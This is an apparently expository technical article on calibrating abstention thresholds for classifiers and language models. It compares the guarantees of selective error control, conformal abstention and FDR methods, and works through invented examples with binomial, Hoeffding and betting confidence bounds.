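# Setting abstention thresholds with confidence bounds: why correct answers are rejected, and what tighter calibration gains and risks

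## Answering or abstaining: the threshold and the error rate it must control

In selective prediction, a model answers some questions and abstains on others. A diagnostic classifier might label most scans and pass the rest to a radiologist, and a question-answering system might reply "I don't know". Older work calls this classification with a reject option. The aim is to make the answers the model does give more reliable, which matters when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that this holds for scientific claims, since endorsing an ineffective treatment usually does more harm than withholding judgement.

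The drawback of abstaining is that some of the withheld answers would have been right. Most systems use a single number, the threshold, to decide which answers to give. It is hard to set the threshold strictly enough to keep the error rate under an agreed limit without withholding more correct answers than that limit requires.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule for a recogniser whose underlying probabilities are fully known, and related its error rate to its rejection rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, recast rejection as a trade-off between risk (the error rate among accepted answers) and coverage (the share of questions answered), and most later work uses their definitions. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*,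 took an already trained network and used labelled data to choose only the threshold, so that the error rate would stay under a user's target with a stated probability. One of their networks, built for the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, misclassified about 6.5% of images when it answered everything. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those.

### A score, a cut-off and some labelled questions

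The model stays fixed throughout. For each answer, the system computes an uncertainty score, U, where a lower value means more confidence. One of many options for U is the entropy of a classifier's output probabilities, which is low when one option dominates. For free text, the system can sample several answers to the same question, group them by meaning and measure how widely they scatter. It can also ask the model how confident it is. The system releases every answer with U at or below the threshold λ and withholds the rest.

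A confidence score used for abstention has to rank answers coherently but need not be a true probability, as Geifman and El-Yaniv point out. With a decent ranking, a system can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 questions about short videos, varying the cut-off on its self-reported confidence. At a loose cut-off, the model answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those answers wrong. At a stricter one, it answered 63.7% and got 9.4% of those wrong.

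The ranking does not determine where to set the threshold. Stated confidence is often wrong, so releasing answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 does not guarantee an error rate of one in ten. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tests setting the threshold directly from stated confidence, using language models that grade text in place of human raters and a target of 85% agreement with humans. On two of the four datasets, this method met the target in none of the random splits.

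So the threshold has to come from a calibration set of labelled questions that the model never saw in training. For each question, the system records the score U and an error indicator E, which is 1 if the model's answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. Setting the threshold then requires only the list of pairs (U, E), not the questions or the model.

Controlling an error rate requires a definition of error. For open-ended questions, *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), a method for setting abstention thresholds, by default counts an answer as correct when an automatic measure of its similarity to the reference answer reaches 0.6. Any error rate controlled using such labels is the rate at which answers fail that similarity test, which can differ from the rate at which they are wrong.

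### What the threshold controls, and what it costs

The selective error rate at a threshold λ is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the system released it:

selective error rate = P(E = 1 and U ≤ λ) / P(U ≤ λ)

Other names for the selective error rate are selective risk and the selection-conditioned error rate (SCER). Some plots label it "FDR", for false discovery rate, though strictly the FDR is the expected share of errors within a batch of released answers. The target, α, is the highest selective error rate the user will tolerate.

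Retention is the share of all questions that get an answer, which is the denominator of that fraction. Power is the share of all correct answers that the system releases. It is a better measure of what is lost by abstaining, because retention also counts the wrong answers the system releases. With overall accuracy a, retention r and selective error rate e, power equals r(1 − e)/a.

Even a perfectly chosen threshold withholds some correct answers, because no real score separates right from wrong cleanly. If one knew the distribution of questions, the best threshold would be the one that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping the selective error rate at or below α. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines an optimal strategy this way. Any answers withheld beyond what that threshold would withhold are excess abstention, which comes from having to choose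 the threshold on limited data. Withholding fewer correct answers at the ideal threshold requires a better score or a better model.

### What "distribution-free" assumes

Most methods that set thresholds with a guarantee are called distribution-free. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use the term for guarantees that hold at a finite sample size, for any model and any score, with no assumption about the form of the data distribution. Such a guarantee does not make a bad score useful. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its uncertainty scores are random noise. Every threshold then has a selective error rate of 20%, so the model can meet a 10% target only by answering nothing.

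One assumption remains, that the calibration questions resemble the questions to come. It usually takes the form of exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution, so a new question could just as well have been any of the calibration questions. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent, as Shafer and Vovk (2007) explain in *A tutorial on conformal prediction*. Suppose someone picks one of two differently biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are exchangeable because their order carries no information, but they are not independent because early tosses give evidence about which coin was picked. Some guarantees need only exchangeability, while others, including those that treat the number of errors as a binomial count, need independent draws.

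The assumption fails easily in practice. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system calibrated on scans, half of them from infants, and then deployed where infants make up 5% of patients. The effect of such a shift is hard to predict. When Ortiz cut the number of video frames per question from 18 to 6, the error rate at the same threshold stayed at about 9%, but retention fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Calibration theory did not guarantee this outcome or rule out a rise in errors.

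### A worked example with nine thresholds

In an invented example, a model answers 800 of 1,000 calibration questions correctly. The user sets a target of α = 0.10 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, which means that the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to a threshold with a true selective error rate above 10% is at most 5%. As *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes, the observed error rate can change only when λ crosses one of the calibration scores, so there are at most 1,000 thresholds worth distinguishing. Nine are enough to show the problem, and each is named after the number of calibration answers it releases.

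| Answers released | Errors among them | Observed selective error rate | Correct answers released | Observed power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 196 | 24.5% |
| 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 386 | 48.3% |
| 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 475 | 59.4% |
| 600 | 40 | 6.7% | 560 | 70.0% |
| 650 | 50 | 7.7% | 600 | 75.0% |
| 700 | 63 | 9.0% | 637 | 79.6% |
| 740 | 73 | 9.9% | 667 | 83.4% |
| 800 | 92 | 11.5% | 708 | 88.5% |
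| 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 800 | 100% |

The last answers added are much less accurate than the average. Going from 700 to 740 answers adds 40, and 10 of them are wrong, an error rate of 25%. The overall error rate stays under 10% only because the first few hundred answers are so accurate.

The loosest threshold whose observed error rate is under 10% is the 740 threshold, which keeps 667 of the 800 correct answers. Choosing it on that basis gives no guarantee about the error rate, for two separate reasons.

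The first is ordinary sampling noise. Suppose the threshold that releases 740 answers had been fixed in advance and had a true error rate of 11%. The expected number of errors would be about 81, but 73 or fewer would still occur about 18% of the time. The user agreed to a 5% chance of a miss, and 73 errors in 740 answers are too many to rule one out at that level.

The second is that nobody fixed the threshold in advance. The rule selected the loosest row in the table that passed, and a row can pass because its threshold is safe or because this sample happened to contain few errors. If the observed rates in the table were the true ones, 740 would be safe and 800, at 11.5%, would not. Yet in roughly one out of ten fresh calibration sets of 1,000 questions, the 800 threshold would show an observed error rate of 10% or less, and the rule would then deploy it or a looser one. Because the rule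 selects only thresholds that pass this check, a passing observed rate can't also serve as evidence that the true rate is under 10%.

More candidates mean more chances for an unsafe one to pass. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, consider an extreme case in which all the candidates but one safe fallback are unsafe and their sampling errors are independent. If each of m unsafe candidates has probability q of passing by luck, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. With q = 5%, that is 37% for nine candidates and over 99% for a hundred. Real thresholds are far less independent, since the 740 threshold releases all 700 answers that the 700 threshold does, plus 40 more. Extra candidates therefore add less risk than in the extreme case, but they still add some. For a closely related selection rule, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that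 the expected loss can exceed the target by an amount of order √(log m / n), where n is the calibration set size, and that no analysis of the same rule can improve on that rate in general.

*Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) also cautions that its calibration algorithm, which searches over thresholds using the calibration labels, does not by itself give a finite-sample guarantee. A guarantee requires the observed error rate to be some margin below the target α, for instance by comparing α with an upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. This margin causes some correct answers to be rejected.

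### Why a stricter threshold can have a higher error rate

The observed error rate rises at every step in the table, but it doesn't always rise as the threshold loosens. Loosening the threshold can't reduce the *number* of released errors, but it can reduce the error rate, because each additional correct answer lowers that rate. An example with twelve answers, sorted from most to least confident, shows this. Its last column is a running total of what later methods call the linear loss: 1 − α for a released error, −α for a released correct answer and 0 for an abstention, here with α = 0.10.

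| Rank by U | Answer | Errors so far | Error rate with λ here | Running linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0 | 0% | −0.1 |
| 2 | correct | 0 | 0% | −0.2 |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 33.3% | 0.7 |
| 4 | correct | 1 | 25.0% | 0.6 |
| 5 | correct | 1 | 20.0% | 0.5 |
| 6 | correct | 1 | 16.7% | 0.4 |
| 7 | correct | 1 | 14.3% | 0.3 |
| 8 | correct | 1 | 12.5% | 0.2 |
| 9 | correct | 1 | 11.1% | 0.1 |
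| 10 | correct | 1 | 10.0% | 0.0 |
| 11 | wrong | 2 | 18.2% | 0.9 |
| 12 | wrong | 3 | 25.0% | 1.8 |

One confident mistake at rank 3 raises the error rate to 33%. Seven correct answers bring it back down to 10%, and then the errors at the end raise it again. Only the thresholds at ranks 1, 2 and 10 meet a 10% target. The last column shows the same result, because the running loss is at or below zero exactly when the error rate is at most α. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that each newly accepted correct answer lowers the running loss by α and each newly accepted error raises it by 1 − α.

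With only twelve answers, much of this is random variation, which fades as the released group grows. But the true error rate can behave the same way if the score ranks answers badly. A language model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample, which gives the false answer a very low uncertainty score. If enough questions involve such misconceptions, the most confident answers are wrong more often than slightly less confident ones, and tightening the threshold raises the error rate.

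How often this happens has to be measured. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), which uses language models as judges, describes the risk as "near-monotonic", meaning that it tends to rise as the threshold loosens. The nine-row table above is not real data, but I would read it the same way if it were.

Angelopoulos and Bates caution that the error rate is not guaranteed to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. This matters because the original version of conformal risk control, a standard method for keeping an average loss under a target, relies on a loss that does. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the method can fail arbitrarily badly without this property, and counts selective classification among the most important cases that lack it.

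## Choosing what the guarantee promises

A 10% error target can mean several things. The threshold is random because it is computed from a random calibration sample, and the questions that arrive later are random too. Guarantees differ in which of these sources of randomness they average over, and in whether they count errors per released answer or per question asked. Four versions are common, and a method that meets one at 10% can miss another by a wide margin.

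### Four meanings of a 10% target

In this section, λ̂ is the threshold that a method picks from its calibration set. Its true retention, r(λ̂), and true selective error rate, e(λ̂), are the values one would measure on an unlimited supply of new questions. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over everything random.

The high-probability guarantee is about the threshold actually in use:

P( e(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

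The probability here is over calibration sets, and δ is the failure probability from the nine-threshold example. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee has this form. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) defines its goal the same way for error rates in general.

The marginal guarantee averages over calibration sets and new questions before it takes a ratio:

𝔼[ r(λ̂) · e(λ̂) ] / 𝔼[ r(λ̂) ] ≤ α

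The marginal false discovery rate is the expected share of questions that get a wrong answer, divided by the expected share that get any answer. Wang and colleagues designed LEC to control this rate.

The false discovery rate (FDR) guarantee concerns a batch of new questions. If a method releases R answers from the batch and V of them are wrong, then

𝔼[ V / max(R, 1) ] ≤ α

The false discovery rate is the fraction of released answers that are wrong in each batch, averaged over batches. A batch with no released answers counts as zero. Jin and Candès (*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, 2022) prove a guarantee on this rate for screening job applicants and drug candidates, and Gui, Jin and Ren (*Conformal Alignment*, 2024) apply it to the outputs of language models.

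The answered-and-wrong guarantee divides by all questions, including those the model declined:

P( E = 1 and U ≤ λ̂ ) ≤ α

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, control this quantity.

The invented cases below show how much the four can differ. The FDR column assumes batches large enough that random variation within a batch is negligible.

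| Case | Calibration sets whose threshold meets 10% | Marginal selective error rate | FDR | Answered and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention is always 50%; half the calibration sets give 6% error, half give 14% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Half give 10% retention and 40% error; half give 90% retention and 6.7% error | 50% | 10% | 23.3% | 5% |
| Nine in ten give 2% retention and 40% error; one in ten gives 90% retention and 4% error | 10% | 10% | 36.4% | 1.1% |
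| All give 20% retention and 25% error | 0% | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| 95% give 10% retention and 10% error; 5% give full retention and 40% error | 95% | 20.3% | 11.5% | 3.0% |

In the second case, suppose each kind of threshold handles 1,000 questions. One releases 100 answers, 40 of them wrong, and the other releases 900, 60 of them wrong. Together they release 1,000 answers, of which 10% are wrong. The FDR gives both thresholds equal weight however many answers they release, so it is the average of 40% and 6.7%, or about 23%.

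### What an average says about one deployment

A deployer usually has only one calibration set. In the first case, half of all deployers get a threshold that runs at 14%, and it stays at 14% however many questions they put through it. The marginal guarantee holds because other deployers, with other calibration sets, run at 6%. Wang and colleagues state in their paper on stability-compensated calibration that the ratio does not condition on the threshold that a particular calibration set produced.

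*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) raises the same objection in outlier detection, the search for unusual data points. It gives the example of a company that buys one expensive data set and builds a detector from it. A marginal guarantee means only that detectors work on average across buyers with different data sets, which may be little comfort to any one buyer. The paper proposes a guarantee that holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of buyers, but in its experiments the detectors with this guarantee sometimes find fewer outliers.

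The marginal guarantee does limit how many answers can come from bad thresholds. If the marginal selective error rate is at most α, then at most half of all released answers, pooled across deployments, can come from thresholds with an error rate of 2α or more. Otherwise, errors in those answers alone would push the pooled rate above α. But the share of deployments with such thresholds can be much larger. In the third case, nine deployments in ten run at 40% error, and the marginal guarantee still holds because they release so few answers.

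How much this matters depends mostly on how many calibration answers fall below the threshold. With about 740 released calibration answers and a true error rate of 10%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. If a rule sets the threshold so that the observed rate is 10%, the true rate will therefore typically be within a point or so of 10%, and above it roughly half the time. With 74 released answers, the standard deviation is 3.5 points, and the true rate could easily be 14% without the deployer knowing.

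### From a high-probability guarantee to an average

The high-probability guarantee implies the marginal one only with some slack, even though it sounds stronger. In the last row of the table, 95% of thresholds meet the target, but the few that miss it release ten times as many answers and raise the pooled error rate to 20.3%.

The size of the slack follows from the linear loss in the twelve-answer example. For one calibration set, the mean linear loss on new questions is r(λ̂) · (e(λ̂) − α).

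- If the threshold meets the target, this mean is at most 0.
- If it misses, the mean is at most 1 − α, which would require the system to answer every question and get every one wrong.
- Misses have probability at most δ, so the mean over all calibration sets is at most (1 − α)δ.

The marginal selective error rate exceeds α by exactly the overall mean linear loss divided by expected retention. Hence

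marginal selective error rate ≤ α + (1 − α)δ / expected retention

Wang and colleagues obtain the same expression for failures of a preliminary certification step in their own method, and the algebra carries over unchanged.

With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 17.5% at 60% retention and 32.5% at 20% retention. These figures are pessimistic because they allow for a model that is always wrong. A threshold can't release more errors than the model makes, so if the model's overall error rate is ε, the bound exceeds α by only (1 − α)εδ / expected retention. For a model that is wrong on 20% of questions, the two bounds fall to 11.5% and 14.5%. A smaller δ lowers them further. Most real thresholds with a high-probability guarantee also produce error rates below the target, which lowers the average.

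A marginal guarantee does not imply a useful high-probability guarantee. The first case in the table meets the marginal guarantee exactly but fails the high-probability guarantee for every δ below 50%.

### What conformal abstention controls

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues make a language model say "I don't know" when its sampled answers to a question disagree too much. Their loss is 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Unlike selective error, this loss never falls as the threshold loosens, so they can use conformal risk control in its original form.

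The rule is short. Let k(λ) be the number of calibration answers, out of n, that are released at λ and wrong. The method picks the loosest threshold with

( k(λ) + 1 ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ α

The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the next question is also an error. It adds a margin of order 1/n, whereas a standard confidence bound needs one of order 1/√n. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 10% target, the rule permits at most 99 released errors.

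In the earlier example with nine thresholds, the rule would accept the one that releases 800 answers, 92 of them wrong. The observed selective error rate there is 11.5%, which is above the user's target. With a target of 21%, the rule would release every answer, because the model is wrong only 20% of the time when it answers everything.

The limit on the selective error rate is this guarantee's limit divided by retention, the fraction of questions answered. If the system answers only a fifth of the questions, a guarantee that at most 5% of all questions get a wrong answer allows 25% of released answers to be wrong.

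Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two ways of filtering answers to trivia questions from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model. A filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. A separately trained selector released answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Multiplying the two rates for each method gives the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is 4.6% for the filter and 4.5% for the selector. Conformal abstention controls this share, which is nearly the same for both methods, but a user who sees an answer has more reason to trust it if it came from the selector.

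A user who wants 10% selective error could tighten the limit on the answered-and-wrong rate, say to 2% if retention is 20%. But tightening the limit also lowers retention, so the limit has to be recalculated. Adjusting it after looking at retention on the calibration set also breaks the proof, which assumes α is fixed in advance. Converting in the opposite direction is easy, because a marginal guarantee on selective error at α keeps the answered-and-wrong rate at or below α times expected retention.

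The bound in conformal abstention also holds only on average over calibration sets, so it has the weakness described above. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues consider how to strengthen it. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its mean, but with α and δ both at 5%, it shows only that the error rate stays below 100% with 95% probability.

Splitting the calibration data does better. For δ = 5%, one divides the data into three parts, calibrates a threshold on each and deploys the strictest. Each threshold has at most a 1/e chance (about 37%) of giving an answered-and-wrong rate more than e ≈ 2.72 times the target, so the chance that all three exceed that limit is at most 5%. The strictest threshold has the lowest answered-and-wrong rate, so it exceeds the limit only if all three do. For a 5% target, this gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most 13.6%.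 Guaranteeing 5% with the same confidence would require calibrating to a target of about 1.8%. The paper's experiments omit this version because it would abstain so often. The method also fails for selective error, because the strictest threshold may not have the lowest error rate.

### Selecting from a batch with conformal p-values

Jin and Candès show how ordinary conformal prediction can fail when it is used to select cases. The method gives each case a set of plausible labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They applied it to a data set in which only 3% of compounds are active against HIV, and selected every compound whose set contained only the label "active". About 80% of the selected compounds were inactive. The 90% guarantee still held, because it covers all compounds, most of which nobody would select. Raising it to 99% still left more than 35%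 of the selected compounds inactive.

Their remedy gives each new case a conformal p-value. For abstention, in the simplified form that Gui and colleagues use, the p-value of new question j is

p_j = ( 1 + number of wrong calibration answers with U ≤ U_j ) / ( n + 1 )

A small p_j means that the model made few of its calibration mistakes with as much confidence as this answer. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the chance that p_j is at most t *and* the answer is wrong is at most t. So a system that releases an answer whenever p_j ≤ α has the answered-and-wrong guarantee. Ties aside, this is the same rule as conformal abstention. For a batch of one, the FDR is also the chance that the answer is released and wrong, since V / max(R, 1) is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

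For a batch of m questions, the method applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and releases those k answers. Gui and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the loosest cut-off t on the score for which

( m / (n + 1) ) × ( 1 + calibration errors at or below t ) / ( batch answers at or below t ) ≤ α

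The system uses the calibration set to estimate the number of errors below t in the batch, but it can count the batch answers below t directly because scoring them requires no labels. In the nine-row example, one threshold released 740 calibration answers, 73 of them wrong. For a new batch of 500 questions, the estimated number of errors below that threshold is 500/1,001 × 74, or about 37. If 370 batch answers fall below the threshold, the estimated errors are just under 10% of them and the threshold passes. If only 360 do, the share is 10.3% and the threshold fails.

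The cut-off therefore depends on the batch, so the same answer could be released in one batch and withheld in another. In return, the guarantee needs no δ and no correction for the number of cut-offs searched. Gui and colleagues tested the method on batches of 500 trivia questions with two older models. At a 5% target, it released about half of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's correct answers and almost none of the weaker OPT-13B's. The average error fraction stayed within the target for both models.

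The FDR and the marginal selective error rate differ most when all of a model's answers are wrong. Any method that ever releases an answer then has a marginal selective error rate of 100%, while its FDR is the probability that a batch contains a released answer, which a method can keep under 10%. Gui and colleagues cite this as one reason why Benjamini and Hochberg preferred the FDR. However, it also means that a method can meet a 10% FDR target by releasing nothing in nine batches out of ten and only errors in the tenth.

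Even with a well-behaved model, the error fraction in one batch can be far from its average. If a batch has 20 released answers and each is independently wrong with probability 10%, the chance that at least four are wrong is about 13%.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses this with an upper bound on the error fraction in the batch at hand. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every cut-off simultaneously, so a user can inspect the bound at each cut-off before deciding how much to release. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee does not permit this because it requires α to be fixed beforehand. In outlier detection, where the idea is easiest to see, the ranks of ordinary new points among the calibration scores have a joint distribution that depends only on the two sample sizes. Song and colleagues simulate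 that distribution to find how extreme a batch's ranks can be by chance, and they extend the approach to the selection problem of Jin and Candès.

### Matching the promise to the use

The FDR guarantee suits batch screening. A hospital with 500 machine-written radiology reports, or a laboratory with a library of compounds, has every case before it selects any, and each false selection wastes a similar amount of follow-up work. If the result for one particular batch matters more than the average over many batches, the bound of Song and colleagues is the better choice. Neither guarantee fits a chatbot that must answer each question as it arrives, because the cut-off depends on later questions too.

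The marginal guarantee makes sense for a system that recalibrates often on fresh labels, because the operator's error rate over many recalibrations will be close to the average that the guarantee describes. Suppose that each week's threshold has an error rate of either 6% or 14% with equal probability, independently of other weeks, and that retention is the same every week. The average over 52 weeks has a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so the yearly error rate would nearly always fall between 9% and 11%. Averaging works less well if each week's calibration set reuses most of last week's labels, because one unlucky sample then affects many thresholds.

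The choice of guarantee also depends on who bears the errors. When a vendor calibrates separately for a thousand clients, high and low error rates average out for the vendor, but a client whose threshold gives a 14% error rate still bears those errors.

The answered-and-wrong guarantee suits cases where the concern is total harm. A service that receives 10,000 questions a day and can correct 500 mistakes needs to keep wrong answers to 5% of all questions asked, and it can set that limit without knowing how many questions the model declines. The 5% is a poor figure to show users, because they see only the released answers and will probably read it as the chance that the answer in front of them is wrong.

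For a single threshold that will stay in place for a long time, the high-probability guarantee is the only one of the four that describes what the deployer will experience. As questions accumulate, the observed error rate settles at that threshold's true rate, with no thresholds from other calibration sets to average it out. However, the guarantee doesn't limit how badly the unlucky 5% of thresholds miss the target, and its safety margin means the system gives fewer answers. A deployer who could accept an 11% error rate might reasonably decide that the marginal guarantee is close enough when there are several thousand released calibration answers, but with only a few hundred, the difference between the two guarantees is too large to ignore.

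## Bounding the error rate at one threshold

A high-probability guarantee limits the true selective error rate of the threshold in use, but a calibration set only shows how many of the released answers were wrong. The simplest case is a single threshold fixed before anyone looks at the labels. At that threshold, the system answers m of the n calibration questions and gets k of those m wrong. The observed selective error rate is ê = k/m, and the task is to find how far above ê the true rate, e, could plausibly be.

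If the questions are independent draws, each released answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Given m, the count k is therefore binomial, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. Dong and Shinnou (2026) prove this for answers from language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Because this holds for every m, a bound computed from m and k is valid even though m is random.

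Dong and Shinnou state their theorem for exchangeable data, but their proof, like any argument from binomial counts, needs independent draws. If one coin toss decided whether the model got 0% or 20% of all its released answers wrong, half the calibration sets would contain no errors. With 200 released answers, the exact 95% bound for those sets would be 1.5%, below the overall error rate of 10%. The bound would therefore be too low half the time instead of at most 5% of the time.

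### Upper bounds and p-values

An upper confidence bound is computed from the calibration data and is at least e with probability 1 − δ or more. The threshold passes if the bound is at most α.

The same decision can be framed as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, meaning e > α. A p-value computed from the data is valid if, for any level u, an unsafe threshold yields a p-value of u or less with probability at most u. If a deployer accepts the threshold only when p ≤ δ, an unsafe threshold passes with probability at most δ. This p-value is computed for a threshold, whereas each conformal p-value in the previous section was computed for a new question.

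The p-value and the upper bound can both be computed from any formula that gives an upper limit on the chance of seeing an error rate as low as ê when the true rate is c. The p-value is the formula's value at c = α. The upper bound is the largest c for which the formula still gives δ or more, so it is the highest error rate that the data have not ruled out. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) explains that the bound is therefore below α exactly when the p-value is below δ.

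A p-value of 3% means that if the threshold's true error rate were α or more, a result at least this good would occur at most 3% of the time. This is different from a 3% chance that the threshold is unsafe.

### Hoeffding and Chernoff

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound:

e ≤ ê + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

The matching p-value is exp(−2m(α − ê)²) when ê is below α, and 1 otherwise. The losses must be independent and lie between 0 and 1. The margin depends only on m and δ, so it is the same whether the model makes few errors or many.

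That is also why the bound is loose. An error indicator with rate e has variance e(1 − e), which is largest, at 0.25, when e is 50%. Hoeffding's margin is wide enough for that worst case, so it is wider than necessary when e is 10% and the variance is only 0.09.

The Chernoff form, which is also due to Hoeffding, takes the error rate into account. Its p-value, for ê below α, is

exp( −m · KL(ê, α) ), where KL(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

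KL is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a coin with bias b fits data with frequency a. It is always at least 2(a − b)², and substituting this lower bound gives the simple Hoeffding bound. For error rates near 10%, KL is closer to 5.6(a − b)², so the exponent is almost three times as large for the same data. Some slack remains because the exponential overestimates the binomial probability, often several times over.

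### Hoeffding–Bentkus and the exact binomial bound

Bates and colleagues combine the Chernoff form with an inequality by Bentkus, and use whichever p-value is smaller:

min( exp(−m · KL(ê, α)), 2.718 × P( Binomial(m, α) ≤ ⌈mê⌉ ) )

The symbols ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. This Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value works for any independent losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of false claims in a long answer. Bentkus showed that 0/1 losses are the worst case up to the constant 2.718, so the binomial distribution can replace an unknown one if its tail probability is multiplied by that constant.

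When the losses really are 0 or 1, there is no reason to pay it. The p-value is then just the binomial probability itself:

P( Binomial(m, α) ≤ k )

The corresponding upper bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the largest c for which P(Binomial(m, c) ≤ k) is at least δ. Software computes it as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k. The bound assumes independent 0/1 errors with a common rate. Bates and colleagues recommend it for every 0/1 loss, and Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same binomial probability for selective classification in *Learn then Test*.

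### Bounds from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, take a different route. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, one released answer at a time, that the error rate is below some candidate rate c. Each answer with loss L multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 − ν(L − c)

The stake ν lies between 0 and 1, and the gambler must set it before seeing the next label. The game is fair if the true rate is c, and the gambler loses money on average if the true rate is higher. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 5%, a gambler who turns one unit into more than 20 has ruled out c and every higher rate. The upper bound is the smallest c ruled out this way.

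The losses must lie between 0 and 1, and each must have the same expected value given the earlier ones, which is a weaker condition than independence. The stakes determine how tight the bound is. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of this framework. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead adjust the stakes as the data arrive, so the bound can be tighter when the losses vary little.

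Such adjustment helps most with graded losses. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, the betting bound was the tightest valid bound for every graded distribution they tried. For 0/1 losses it performed about as well as Hoeffding–Bentkus, though Hoeffding–Bentkus was tighter more often, especially at low error rates. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) also describes the betting bound as typically tighter than other bounds with finite-sample proofs, but notes that it holds only at a single fixed threshold.

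### The nine thresholds again

The table below applies three of these bounds to the invented example with 1,000 calibration questions, α = 10% and δ = 5%. The bounds in each row hold for that row's threshold alone, so choosing among the rows after seeing the results would need a further correction.

| Released | Errors | Observed rate | Hoeffding bound | Chernoff bound | Clopper–Pearson bound | Exact p-value |
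|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 4.5% | under 0.01% |
| 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 9.6% | 6.2% | 5.4% | under 0.01% |
| 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 10.5% | 7.7% | 6.9% | under 0.01% |
| 600 | 40 | 6.7% | 11.7% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| 650 | 50 | 7.7% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| 700 | 63 | 9.0% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 11.0% | 21% |
| 740 | 73 | 9.9% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 11.9% | 48% |
| 800 | 92 | 11.5% | 15.8% | 14.5% | 13.5% | 93% |
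| 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 23.9% | 23.2% | 22.2% | over 99.9% |

With Hoeffding's bound, only the 400 threshold passes. Its margin is √(2.996/800) = 6.1 percentage points, where 2.996 is ln(1/0.05), and adding the observed 3.5% error rate gives an upper bound of 9.6%. The 500 threshold has a smaller margin, 5.5 points, but a higher observed error rate, and it fails with an upper bound of 10.5%.

The threshold that releases 200 answers also fails, even though only 2% of them are wrong. Its margin is √(2.996/400) = 8.7 points, so it would pass only if the observed error rate were at most 1.3%. With no errors, a threshold still needs 150 released answers to pass the Hoeffding test at this target. The exact test needs 29, because 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%.

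Clopper–Pearson passes every threshold up to 650. If the true error rate at 650 were 10%, we would expect 65 errors and would see 50 or fewer 2.6% of the time. The upper bound is the lower rate at which that probability rises to 5%, which is 9.6%. At the 700 threshold, a 10% rate would produce 70 errors on average and 63 or fewer 21% of the time, so the evidence is far too weak to rule out that rate.

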